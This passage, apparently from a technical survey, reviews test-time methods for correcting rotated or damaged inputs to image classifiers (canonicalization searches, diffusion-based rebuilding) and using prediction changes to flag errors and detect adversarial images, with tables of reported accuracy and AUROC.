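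The choice of search method made less difference. Each method could run the classifier 60 times per input, with a step that needed a gradient counting as two runs. On 3D objects, accuracy averaged over three scores ranged from 36.0% to 41.9%, depending on the method. The most accurate method there, which was also the best overall, spreads random candidates evenly over the family of transformations and then makes small changes to the most promising ones to lower their scores.

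### The cost to pictures that were already upright

Searching for a correction on every input lowers accuracy when most inputs need none. Singhal and colleagues measured this on ImageNet pictures that were either upright or rotated by a random multiple of 45°. The last column shows what a perfect correction would achieve, given that rotating a picture and then rotating it back loses its corners.

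| Classifier | Upright: alone → FoCAL | Turned: alone → FoCAL | Turned, perfect correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% → 64.4% | 49.0% → 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% → 72.7% | 58.8% → 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% → 75.2% | 67.0% → 73.9% | 75.3% |

ResNet-50 gains 13.4 points on turned pictures and loses 8.9 on upright ones. If a share $q$ of the pictures is turned, the net change is $13.4q - 8.9(1-q)$, which is positive only if $q$ exceeds 40%. For CLIP, the break-even point is about 22%. Few photo collections contain that many turned pictures.

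The loss can be much smaller when pose is easier to determine. *CANIS* (2026) uses a program that puts 3D shapes into a standard pose. One network classified 93.96% of the original shapes correctly, and 93.23% after the program had processed them. Without correction, it classified only 11.95% of randomly rotated shapes correctly.

Lindner and colleagues limit the damage with two gates. The selection gate starts a search only if the input's score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The acceptance gate keeps the result only if its score is lower than the original's. In the cat example, a threshold of −5 would trigger a search for the sideways photo, which scores −3.41, and the acceptance gate would keep the turned version, which scores −6.02. A photo of an upright cat with a score of −6 would go straight to the classifier.

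The acceptance gate does very little unless it has a margin, because without one it's equivalent to including the unaltered picture among the candidates. When Lindner and colleagues required the score to fall by at least a tenth of its usual range, the trade-off improved on sketches, but fewer pictures were corrected. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) suggests the same remedy for a quite different kind of model, after a confidence-guided search helped under large rotations but did harm at 0°.

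Gating preserves most of the accuracy on unaltered inputs and a good part of the gain on altered ones. The results on pasted objects may overstate how well the gates work, though, because the objects' odd backgrounds make them easy to recognise as unfamiliar. A rotated holiday photo would be harder to detect.

Canonicalization is for classifiers that can't be retrained, because retraining works better when it's possible. On handwritten letters and digits that were randomly rotated, stretched and slanted, canonicalization without gates reached 56.1% accuracy, while a network trained on such pictures reached 82.1%. On the unaltered characters, they reached 64.4% and 83.2%.

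### Getting stuck in the wrong place

In *Tilt your Head*, Schmidt and Stober (2024) had earlier built a search that undoes one kind of distortion at a time. It tries 17 rotations, keeps the best few, tries rescaling each of those, and then tries slanting. It keeps at most one candidate per label so that the search doesn't focus on a single label. If a picture could be a rotated 5 or a 9, the search keeps both, and the one that ranks lower after the rotations can still rank higher after a later step.

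Plain energy was unreliable as a score. On small pictures of clothing, it favoured versions lying on their side, apparently because those contain many horizontal edges, which the classifier had learned to respond to. The search therefore scored each candidate by how sharply the confidence, after smoothing, peaked there compared with its neighbours. On randomly rotated, rescaled and slanted pictures, the search raised accuracy from 50% to 89% for digits, from 32% to 66% for traffic signs and from 26% to 38% for clothing. For a vision transformer on the pasted ImageNet objects, the search reached 49.0%, and averaging over rotations reached 49.5%.

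The underlying difficulty is that the score has many dips as the picture turns, and a search can settle in the wrong one. Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*, replace the hunt for a single lowest point with random sampling. Each transformation gets a probability that rises as the energy $E$ of the corrected picture falls:

$$p(g \mid x) \propto e^{-E(g^{-1}(x))}$$

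where $g$ is the distortion that the picture may have suffered and $g^{-1}$ undoes it. (The full formula has a correction for transformations that stretch or shrink the space of inputs.) The sampler starts from a random transformation and a heavily smoothed version of the energy, in which the small dips have vanished. It then moves toward lower energy while the smoothing is gradually reduced, so that it should already be near a deep dip by the time the small ones return. From several such runs, the program keeps the result with the lowest energy.

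Kim and colleagues compared this with other searches that used the same two scores. One score was the classifier's own energy, and the other came from a separate model trained to represent ordinary digits. The table gives accuracy on distorted digits for a classifier that gets 99.35% of undistorted digits right.

| Search | Classifier's own energy | Separate model of digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 55.5% |
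| Schmidt and Stober's tree | 67.2% | 46.0% |
| FoCAL's search | 67.0% | 86.4% |
| Following the gradient | 73.8% | 94.4% |
| Diffusion sampling | 82.6% | 97.0% |

Three of the four searches did much better with the separate model's score, but the tree search with that score did worse than no correction at all, so the search and the score have to suit each other. In the first column, where no second model was involved, the classifier's error rate still fell from 44.5% to 17.4%, so its logits contained a good deal of information about which way up the digit should be.

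FoCAL's results suggest a compromise between searching and averaging. Singhal and colleagues used a program that builds a 3D model from one photo to generate 60 views of each object, then ranked the views. Classifying only the top-ranked view gave 79.5% accuracy. Averaging the predictions for the top ten gave 84.5%, compared with 76.4% for averaging ten random views.

### A changed label as a warning

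A developer can also keep the original prediction and use the canonical form to test it. If the classifier labels the sideways cat "dog" and its canonical form "cat", at least one label is wrong. In an ordinary consistency check, the altered copy is usually a little less familiar to the classifier than the original, so a changed label may well be a mistake on the copy. The canonical form is supposed to be more familiar than the original, so the original label is more likely to be the mistake.

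Accuracy figures give a rough idea of how well such a warning would work. Canonicalization raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the pasted objects by 12.7 points. At least 12.7% of its predictions therefore went from wrong to right, so a changed label would have caught at least 24% of the errors. On upright ImageNet photographs, FoCAL lowered the accuracy of the same type of network by 8.9 points, so at least 12% of the correct predictions would have set off a false alarm.

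The search provides two other signals without extra computation. A large drop in the score means that the original was in an unusual pose. If the score is still high for even the best version, the pose probably isn't the problem, and neither label is very reliable.

None of this has been properly tested. Lindner and colleagues, Schmidt and Stober, Singhal and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all measured accuracy after the correction, and some also measured how well it restored the pose. None reported an AUROC for separating wrong original predictions from right ones. Singhal and colleagues distinguished upright from turned pictures with 95% accuracy by comparing a picture's score with those of its two quarter turns, but a classifier can still label a turned picture correctly.

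*REFIT* (Tang, 2026) is the nearest thing to a direct test, using wearable motion sensors. The program corrects for a watch moved to the other wrist or a strapped-on sensor put back the wrong way round. After each correction, it estimates the model's accuracy from the share of readings above a confidence threshold. If the estimate is low, the program prompts the user to put the sensor on again. Tang counted a correction as successful if it brought accuracy within ten points of its normal level. Across 6,606 cases, estimates made after the correction separated successful corrections from failed ones far better than estimates made before it.

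That result supports looking at confidence after canonicalization as well as before. But each case is a whole set of recordings from one person, so the result doesn't show that the method can pick out a single wrong prediction. A direct test on pictures would be easy to run. It would mix upright and rotated photographs in realistic proportions and measure how much the changed label and the drop in score add to the original softmax confidence.

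There is reason to expect them to add something when the input really is rotated. The redundancy argument fails when the original output is misleading, and confidence can be a poor sign of a wrong pose. In Shi and Gong's tests of 3D reconstruction, the two networks whose results worsened most on rotated photos gave a rotated photo lower confidence than an upright one in only 70% and 62% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

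A canonicalized system needs a different test from an ordinary classifier. If its search for the rotation to undo were perfect, rotating the input would never change the prediction, so comparing predictions across rotated copies would be useless. When the search is imperfect, disagreement between those predictions mostly comes from search errors.

### When the familiar pose is the wrong one

The search favors versions that look typical, but a typical pose may not be the true one. A score based on familiarity can't be used to distinguish a 9 from an upside-down 6. Schmidt and Stober removed every 9 from their digit tests for this reason, so their 89% doesn't cover the hardest case.

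Photographs are less ambiguous because they contain many signs of which way is down. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) describes a network trained to estimate how far a photo has been turned. Of 5,150 estimates, 97.3% were within 10° of the true angle. More than half of the rest were off by about 90° or 180°, typically on close-ups and symmetrical scenes. Some collections, such as photos of objects taken from directly above, have no usual pose. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) trains a network to do the aligning and lists this as a limitation, because its method assumes that one pose dominates the data.

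When few pictures are rotated, even a program with a low error rate can spoil more pictures than it fixes. Shi and Gong tried two ready-made programs that detect a photo's orientation. The programs turned at least 95% of the rotated photos upright, but they also turned 3% to 5% of the photos that were already upright. At those rates, if 20 photos in 1,000 were sideways, the programs would fix 19 or 20 of them and spoil 29 to 49 others. A third program, which estimates the direction of gravity, left all 407 upright photos alone and fixed 97% of the sideways ones, but only 15% of the upside-down ones.

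A tiny change in the input can also change the prediction when two orientations have nearly equal energies. Suppose a handwritten 6 has an energy of −8.00 as given and −7.98 after a half turn. The program doesn't rotate it, and the classifier returns "6" with a confidence of 0.98. Now suppose a speck of dust changes the two energies to −7.97 and −7.99. The program rotates the image by a half turn, and the classifier returns "9", again with a confidence of 0.98. The final confidence doesn't reflect how close the choice between orientations was.

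*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (Lin and Levie, 2025) avoids the jump by searching separately for each class. One search finds the pose that looks most like a 6, another finds the pose that looks most like a 9, and the program compares the two best scores. The digit above might score 0.96 as a 6 and 0.95 as a 9, and the speck of dust might change those scores to 0.95 and 0.96. The label can still change, but the scores move only slightly, and their closeness shows that the picture is ambiguous. Lin and Levie prove that the scores vary continuously with the input under fairly mild conditions. They train their networks with the search in place, so the method doesn't carry over directly to a classifier that has already been trained.

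Part of the idea could apply to a finished classifier. Schmidt and Stober's search already keeps one candidate per label, and a close runner-up seems a good reason to send the picture to a person. They examined the runner-up to see whether choosing it instead would raise accuracy. For some distortions it would have, but they found no reliable way to tell when it would.

### Choosing the family

These searches can undo only the distortions the developer thought of. If a photo is badly lit and the family contains only rotations, the search will still return whichever rotation scores lowest. Singhal and colleagues list the choice of family as an open problem, while Lindner and colleagues assume the family is known.

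Correcting with the wrong family of transformations can give lower accuracy than making no correction. In one of Tang's datasets, a model trained on one wrist was 44.0% accurate on the other. The sensors' axes were labelled differently from those in the other datasets, and applying the standard mirror transformation lowered accuracy to 36.3%. A search over all 48 ways of reordering and reversing the three axes raised accuracy to 58.5%.

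A larger family of transformations isn't always better, because it spreads the same number of candidates more thinly and gives wrong candidates more chances to score well. On distorted digits, Lindner and colleagues got better results when they searched a narrower range of stretches and slants than the digits had undergone.

Tang uses the user's recordings to choose a correction. The program fits six families of change, including rotations, reflections and shifts in a sensor's zero level, to half of the recordings. It then measures how much of the mismatch with the training data each family removes on the other half. A family that fits only the noise in the first half doesn't reduce the mismatch in the second. If no family removes much of the mismatch, or there was little to begin with, the program leaves the recordings unchanged. This method identified artificial changes far more reliably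 than picking the correction that made the model most confident. It works because one user supplies many recordings with the same fault. A fixed camera that someone has knocked askew would also supply many images with the same fault, but a single photo from an unknown source doesn't.

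## Rebuilding a damaged input with a generative model

A program can undo a rotation by turning the picture back, but it can't fully reverse noise, blur or fog, because they destroy information about the scene. It can instead use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce pictures like its training pictures, to replace the damaged picture with a plausible undamaged one. If the model learned from the same data as the classifier, the rebuilt picture should be easier to classify than the damaged one. As with canonicalization, the developer can adopt the label the classifier gives the rebuilt picture or treat a changed label as a warning.

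### An example in one dimension

Suppose a classifier sorts objects by a single sensor reading. Readings are about 0 for class A and about 4 for class B, and the classifier labels everything above 2 as B. A fault then adds 2.5 to every reading, so a class A object has a reading of about 2.5 and gets the label B.

Subtracting the fault brings the reading back to 0 and changes the label to A, which exposes the error. This works only if someone knows about the fault. A program that has only the positions of the training readings would move 2.5 to the nearest cluster, which is B's at 4. The label would stay B, and the moved reading would look like a perfect example of B, making the wrong label seem correct.

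Moving a reading to the nearest cluster can never change its label here, because the classifier's boundary lies halfway between the clusters. Rebuilding can expose an error only if the generative model handles the damage better than the classifier does. You can't tell from a single number whether it has been damaged, but a noisy picture has grain even on surfaces that should be smooth. A generative model can learn to treat that grain as damage while the classifier still makes errors because of it.

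Most of these methods use diffusion models, which add random noise to the input before rebuilding it, so the outcome depends partly on chance. The table shows what an ideal diffusion model would do with the sensor readings if both classes were equally common and their clusters were very narrow.

| Spread of the added noise | Faulty A (reads 2.5) rebuilt as A | Sound A (reads 0) rebuilt as B |
|---|---|---|
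| 0.3 | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 34% |

Adding more noise makes the faulty reading more likely to reach the right cluster, but only because the noise erases the reading. The probability never exceeds one half, and sound readings also start to change class. *NADD* (2026), which is about removing an attacker's changes, points out that the theory behind this kind of rebuilding guarantees a realistic result but not one of the same class.

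### Diffusion-driven adaptation

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and having the network predict the noise. A picture $x_0$ after $t$ steps of added noise is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 toward 0 as $t$ grows. A trained model can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture emerges.

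Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, started from the damaged picture instead. Their method, diffusion-driven adaptation, has four steps:

1. The program adds noise to the input for $N$ steps, which buries fine-grained damage.
2. A diffusion model trained on undamaged ImageNet photographs removes the noise in $N$ steps.
3. During each of those steps, the program estimates the finished picture and compares it with the input. It shrinks and re-enlarges both, so that only coarse structure remains, and nudges the picture to reduce the difference.
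4. The unchanged classifier runs on the input and on the rebuilt picture, and the program averages the two sets of probabilities.

The damage remains if $N$ is too small, but the model may rebuild a different object if $N$ is too large. The guidance in step 3 eases this trade-off. Before averaging, ResNet-50 labelled 19.5% of noisy pictures correctly without guidance and 48.7% with it. On blurred pictures, guidance lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 13.9% to 12.0%, though it helped two newer networks.

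Averaging the classifier's outputs for the original and rebuilt pictures gives the more confident output more influence on the prediction. Suppose a foggy picture gets 0.6 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", and its rebuilt version gets 0.3 and 0.4. The averages are 0.45 and 0.35, so the prediction is still "cat". Gao and colleagues found that averaging prevented large drops in accuracy on pictures with fog or low contrast. However, it also allows a confident wrong prediction on the rebuilt picture to override a less confident correct one on the original.

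The main test used ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage at the highest of five strengths.

| Classifier | Undamaged | Damaged | Damaged, with rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 18.7% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 33.1% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.9% | 45.6% | 49.4% |

On a second set of damage types, chosen to differ from these, rebuilding raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4% but lowered Swin-T's from 44.2% to 43.8%.

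Rebuilding works on each picture separately, which is an advantage over methods that adjust the classifier as pictures arrive. One such method, Tent, beat rebuilding on the main test when pictures came in shuffled batches of 64, with Swin-T reaching 43.3% accuracy. When pictures came one at a time, Swin-T's accuracy with Tent fell to 0.1%.

#### Noise is easy and fog is hard

Results differ greatly across the 15 kinds of damage included in the average. Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025) reran the method with ResNet-50 in *SteeringTTA* and reported results for each kind separately.

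| Damage | Original alone | With rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 50.4% |
| Elastic distortion | 14.6% | 34.2% |
| Pixelation | 30.4% | 47.8% |
| Frost | 20.8% | 27.6% |
| Defocus blur | 12.0% | 12.4% |
| Low contrast | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 18.6% |

Each figure comes from 500 pictures, so the small drop for fog could be chance, but the contrast with noise couldn't be. The guidance explains most of that contrast. Shrinking a picture averages out noise, so the guidance doesn't preserve it. Fog survives shrinking, so the guidance pulls the rebuilt picture back toward the fog. As with the sensor fault, the program can't distinguish this shift from a property of the object.

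In an example from Yu and colleagues, ResNet-50 labelled a frost-covered photograph of a fire salamander "black and gold garden spider", with the salamander among its top five classes. Rebuilding the image strengthened the frost pattern, and the label became "spider web", with the salamander no longer in the top 25. Treating the change as a sign that the original prediction was wrong would have been correct, but adopting the new label would have made the prediction worse.

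Their remedy is to rebuild four versions in parallel and repeatedly drop the less promising ones. Each version's score starts as the total probability of the classes the classifier originally favoured, and gradually shifts toward rewarding a decisive output. This raised average accuracy from 31.1% to 31.6%. Even when the true label guided the choice, which isn't possible in real use, accuracy reached only 33.5%, so choosing better among versions can't help much. The design also looks unsuitable for a consistency check, because it steers the picture toward classes the classifier had already considered, which makes agreement between the two labels weaker evidence that the prediction is correct.

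### Faster rebuilding

Diffusion-driven adaptation took 13.5 seconds per picture on a consumer graphics card. Gao and colleagues cut this to 2.4 seconds by using a faster method to remove the noise, but this lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%.

*Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) made the process much faster by working on a compressed version of the picture. Its editor is an existing image generator trained further on pairs of clean and artificially damaged photographs, always with the instruction "Clean the image". It needs 20 steps and runs 46 times as fast as diffusion-driven adaptation. A second model, trained to reach a similar result in four steps, is about 100 times as fast. ResNet-50 reached 30.5% with the 20-step model and 32.8% with the four-step one, which was fast enough to rebuild each picture several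 times and average the predictions. On the second set of damage types, the gain over the 2022 method was larger, from 29.4% to 47.1%.

Even a quickly rebuilt picture can differ from the classifier's training pictures in new ways. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a method called SDA, whose developers found this mismatch and retrained the classifier on synthetic pictures to address it. This gives up the convenience of leaving the classifier unchanged.

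The mismatch can also turn correct predictions into wrong ones. Developers often train classifiers on rotated, recoloured or blended pictures but usually keep these out of a diffusion model's training data, because the model would learn to produce unnatural pictures. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that rebuilding an unusual picture can therefore make the classifier get it wrong when it would have got the original right. A consistency check would then raise a false alarm about the original picture.

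### Random changes in a compressed space

Another method creates many slightly different reconstructions of a picture instead of one repaired version. *Learning from Random Subspace Exploration* (Jelea, Belbachir and Leordeanu, 2025) does this with principal component analysis (PCA), the simplest kind of autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses an input and then reconstructs it. PCA does this by describing a picture by its position along the directions in which pictures vary most. The method adds random noise to these positions, reconstructs the picture, and averages the classifier's outputs over 15 such copies.

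The spread of the noise along direction $i$ is proportional to $\delta_i / v_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the range of positions along that direction and $v_i$ is the share of the variation that the direction explains. Suppose one direction explains 20% of the variation and has a range of 10, and another explains 0.1% and has a range of 0.7. The noise along the second has 14 times the spread. The copies therefore keep the main structure and scramble the rest, which may include a misleading pattern.

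On CIFAR-100, this method reduced the errors of a vision transformer with 89.9% accuracy by 2%, or about 20 fewer mistakes per 10,000 pictures. That is a tiny improvement, but cropping increased the errors by 34% and rotation increased them by 13%. The method needs no list of label-preserving transformations, so Jelea and colleagues could also use it to predict house prices, where it reduced the error by 3%.

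For each picture, they chose the noise level that gave the most confident averaged output. An error detector shouldn't choose the noise level this way, because doing so favours whichever setting best supports the leading class.

In their underwater videos of salmon, a network marked each pixel as fish or background, and pixels whose outputs varied more across copies had larger errors on average. Where averaging the outputs changed a pixel's label, the original label was wrong and the new one right more than 71% of the time. However, the improvements were mostly near the edges of fish, where the network was already uncertain, so its confidence may have pointed to much the same errors.

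Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, use diffusion to make new views of an undamaged picture. They change its shape or position, add noise, and then remove the noise using the original as a guide. On a task with five unfamiliar classes and one labelled example of each, averaging a picture's features with those of three generated views raised one method's accuracy from 63.3% to 69.3%. Classifiers that already recognise their classes well have less to gain. They also warn that, in an earlier method of this kind, too much noise can change the type of object, which would make the view useless for testing the original label.

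### Using the rebuilt picture to find errors

Gao and colleagues and Yu and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUROC for detecting errors, but changes in accuracy give a lower bound on how many predictions a changed label would flag. Rebuilding pictures with Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 45.2 points, so a changed label would have caught at least 47% of its errors. This is of limited use, since the network was wrong on 95% of those pictures and a user who knew that would reject them all. On foggy pictures, a changed label would have flagged at least 13% of the correct predictions.

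There is better evidence for a much cruder repair, the slight blur that helped Kalita and Singh find errors on noisy pictures.

#### How far the input had to move

A rebuild that confirms the label can still give a warning through the size of the change. In the sensor example, the program moved the faulty reading by 1.5 to make it a typical B. Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, built a score on this idea. For a picture $x$ with predicted class $\hat y$, they search for a small change $\Delta$ that makes the classifier as sure as possible of that class:

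$$\min_{\Delta}\; L(x+\Delta,\,\hat y) + \lambda\|\Delta\|_1$$

Here $L$ is low when the predicted class has a high probability, and the second term penalises large changes. The score compares the classifier's internal features before and after the change. If they hardly differ, the picture was already typical of its predicted class.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.1% accuracy, the 60% of predictions with the best scores were 99.65% accurate. Risk averaged over all levels of coverage was 0.011, compared with 0.024 for a score based on dropout. Harikumar and Rana give no figure for that classifier's softmax confidence, but in *ShiftGuard*, softmax confidence had an average risk of about 0.0086 on a different CIFAR-10 network of similar accuracy. This rough comparison gives no reason to think that the search, which takes several seconds per picture, beats softmax confidence, which requires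 no extra computation. The score did better on another network, trained to curb overconfidence, where it lowered the average risk from 0.009 to 0.006.

*ShiftGuard* also directly measured how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures. This distance detected errors with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence. Adding it to a combination of confidence and entropy lowered the combination's AUROC by 0.042, to 0.881.

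The sensor readings may show why distance does badly on ordinary errors. A reading of 7 is 3 away from the nearest cluster, but it is far from the boundary, so B is probably the right label. A reading of 2.1 is only 1.9 away from the nearest cluster, but either label is almost equally likely. Distance therefore makes the safer prediction look more doubtful. Distance would be the better guide if the 7 came from an object of a third class.

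Shin and Kim made distance more useful by using PCA to remove the feature directions that confidence already covers. The gain in AUROC depended on how well confidence already worked. For two versions of the same transformer, it was 0.0042 for the one with the weaker confidence ranking and 0.0008 for the other. Replacing PCA with an autoencoder made almost no difference. Shin and Kim compared each picture with training pictures of its predicted class, and this choice mattered. On a set of hard natural photographs, using training pictures of every class instead made one transformer's ranking worse than ranking by confidence alone.

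#### Why pixels are a poor place to look

These detectors all measure distance in the classifier's features, which predicts errors much better than distance between pixels. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020), a model trained on the pictures themselves assigned almost the same range of likelihoods to correctly and incorrectly classified pictures. A model of the classifier's features separated the two groups more clearly.

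*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) offers an explanation. With ten classes, one class gets a probability of 99.999% only if the picture is about a million times as likely under that class as under each of the others. A factor of a million is only 6 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, while a picture's log-likelihood runs into the thousands and varies a lot between pictures, so using the wrong class barely changes the total. Backgrounds account for some of the variation. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that, in a program that picks the label with the lowest reconstruction error, the error was concentrated in the background. Removing the background cut accuracy from 91% to 81%.

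Rebuilding a picture from its predicted class can make it look more like that class. In *Style Memory* (2018), a network labelled a handwritten 3 as a 5 with 71% confidence, then redrew it from that label and a record of the digit's style. The drawing looked more like a 5, and its mismatch with the input could serve as a warning that the label may be wrong. When given the label 3 instead, the network drew something closer to a 3.

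A related method finds wrong labels in datasets by training a small autoencoder for each class and checking which one reconstructs a picture best. According to *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024), it works very well when the wrong labels are random but falls behind the best alternatives when they are based on a classifier's confidences. Classifiers make the same kind of plausible confusions, so their mistakes would probably be harder to catch with this method than random ones.

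### Lost detail and invented features

Many diffusion models work at a fixed resolution, often 256 by 256 pixels. Shrinking a web page 1,280 pixels wide to that size reduces letters 12 pixels tall to 2.4 pixels, too small for any model to recover the text reliably. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested rebuilding on web-shop pages and on photographs containing text. The harm to undamaged pictures depended on how the program handled the resolution and how it combined the results of several random rebuilds. One rebuild took 63.7 seconds with a slow version of the method and 1.41 seconds with a fast one, so combining several takes a long time.

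A model can also add things that were not there. *SafeRestore* (2026) compared ways of restoring industrial images before a detector examines them. With raw images or simple enlargement, evidence was lost in 46% to 49% of the images that contained something to find. A trained restoration network cut this to 6.7%, but it also triggered false detections on 51.3% of all images, compared with 3% to 4% for the simpler options. The usual pixel measure did not reveal this problem, because the network's images scored as very close to the originals.

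Gao and colleagues add that a diffusion model can pass on biases in its training data, and may remove unusual attributes of an object or person because they were rare in that data. An invented or missing feature is hard to spot in a picture that otherwise looks clean, so a person who reviews a flagged prediction should see the damaged original next to the rebuilt version.

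## Inputs altered by an adversary

The fifth premise is that nobody chose the input to pass the check. This still holds for an unaware attacker, who knows the classifier but not the check. An informed attacker knows both and looks for a change to the input that produces a wrong label but still passes the check. Consistency checks often work well against unaware attackers and much worse against informed ones.

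### Why small changes rarely survive a transformation

Researchers usually limit an attack to a budget, which is the most it can change each colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets each one move by at most 2. Nobody would notice such a change, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and the attacker chooses the direction of each change so that they all push the classifier toward the same wrong class.

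Suppose, as a simplification, that the classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, and that the weights are all the same size but can be positive or negative. If every change pushes the sum in the same direction, the total effect is 3,072 times that of a single change. If the directions of the changes are unrelated to the weights, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, times that of a single change.

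Mirroring the picture moves each of the adversary's changes to a place with a different weight, so most of them no longer match the weights they were chosen for. The classifier can still recognise the cat, because it has learned to recognise cats facing either way. A slight zoom has a similar effect because it blends neighbouring pixels. For example, if an attack changes a row of pixels from 100 each to 102, 98, 102 and 98, averaging neighbours brings them all back to 100.

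On the picture as submitted, the changes are still intact, so the softmax confidence stays high, as it did for the noisy photo F.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built an early detector on this idea. They argued that pictures contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that an attacker can exploit the surplus. Their "squeezers" remove some of this detail by reducing the number of colour levels or by smoothing.

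The coarsest colour scale has two levels, 0 for black and 1 for white. If an attack raises a nearly black pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, rounding removes the change, because both values round to 0. On handwritten digits, rounding to these two levels raised accuracy under one strong attack from 0% to 100%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by only 0.1 percentage points.

Photographs are harder to protect by rounding, because many of their pixels lie near a rounding threshold, where a small change moves them a whole level. The best single squeezer for photographs replaced each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 block. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 2% to 77% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 94.8% to 89.3%. That loss is a good reason to compare the predictions for the original and squeezed pictures instead of adopting the second.

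The score is the largest difference that any squeezer $q_j$ makes to the class probabilities $p$:

$$s(x) = \max_j \sum_c \left| p_c(x) - p_c(q_j(x)) \right|$$

If squeezing changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1.4 out of a maximum of 2. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary pictures, so that no more than 5% of them would score above it, and then tested the detector on up to eleven kinds of attack.

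| Data | Successful attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The detector did worst against two of the oldest attacks, catching only 21% of one attack's altered CIFAR-10 images and 55% of the other's. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes, which squeezing can't fully remove.

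If only one picture in 1,000 were an attack, the ImageNet detector would raise about 97 false alarms for every right one.

### Results against unaware attackers

Bahat and colleagues got even better results in 2019 with the divergence between a classifier's predictions for a picture and for a single altered copy. For two CIFAR-10 classifiers and one ImageNet classifier, AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.976, depending on whether the copy was mirrored, enlarged by 5% or changed in brightness. The same score had barely beaten softmax confidence at finding natural errors. Combining several transformations did not clearly improve the results.

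They also tried attacks designed to make the classifier more confident in the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence fell to chance or below at detecting these attacks, while the divergence could still detect them.

Kalita and Singh tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks against a standard attack that was not designed to evade the check. The table gives the AUROC for separating attacked pictures from clean ones, so it measures how well a score detects tampering, not errors in general.

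| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, six mild changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, faint noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Distance from training features | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Consistency beat softmax confidence in all 42 runs at every budget, as Kalita and Singh had predicted before the experiment. It also ranked errors much better when they mixed clean and attacked pictures, with an AUROC of 0.87 at the smallest budget, compared with 0.32 for softmax confidence. Adding faint noise was a poor test, presumably because it leaves the attack's changes in place. The best score measured how far the network's internal features moved under the same six changes, so using only the output discards useful evidence.

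An AUROC of 0.023 means that the attacked picture had the higher confidence in about 98% of pairs. A detector that flagged unusually high confidence would have scored 0.977 at the largest budget, better than everything in the table. It would still be a poor choice, because it would work only because this attack happened to push confidence up, and it would miss an attack that stopped soon after the label changed. Any score in the table could likewise have done well partly because of how this particular attack behaves.

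Results on larger images are much weaker. *TriScore* covers ten attacks on four ImageNet networks. Comparing class probabilities across a mirror image and a crop gave an average AUROC of 0.61 in one set of tests and 0.55 in another. Softmax confidence averaged 0.60. Counting changes in the predicted label gave 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.966 that Bahat and colleagues reported for mirrored ImageNet pictures, especially since one of the ten attacks in *TriScore* is from the same family as theirs, and the comparison scored between 0.50 and 0.57 on it. The two papers used different networks and attack settings. Bahat and colleagues also appear to count an ImageNet attack as successful only if the right class drops out of the top five, which probably takes a larger change to the picture. Whatever the reason, a high AUROC on one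 network and one attack doesn't guarantee a high one on others, even if the attacker knows nothing about the check.

### Results against informed attackers

Bahat and colleagues also tested the detector against attackers who knew everything about it and wanted a particular wrong label. The researchers set the detector to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary pictures. The last column gives the average distortion of the pictures on the 0 to 255 colour scale.

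| Attacker and check | Attacks that pass | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware, mirror image | 2% | 0.75 |
| Informed, mirror image | 100% | 1.64 |
| Informed, mirror image, sharpened | 53% | 7.54 |
| Informed, half-pixel shift, sharpened | 84% | 4.17 |

The plain check went from stopping nearly every attack to stopping none, and the extra distortion was still too small to see. Bahat and colleagues then sharpened the probabilities before comparing them, which focuses the comparison on the few highest-ranked classes. When it used the mirror image, the sharpened check stopped almost half of the attacks, and those that passed had visibly damaged the picture.

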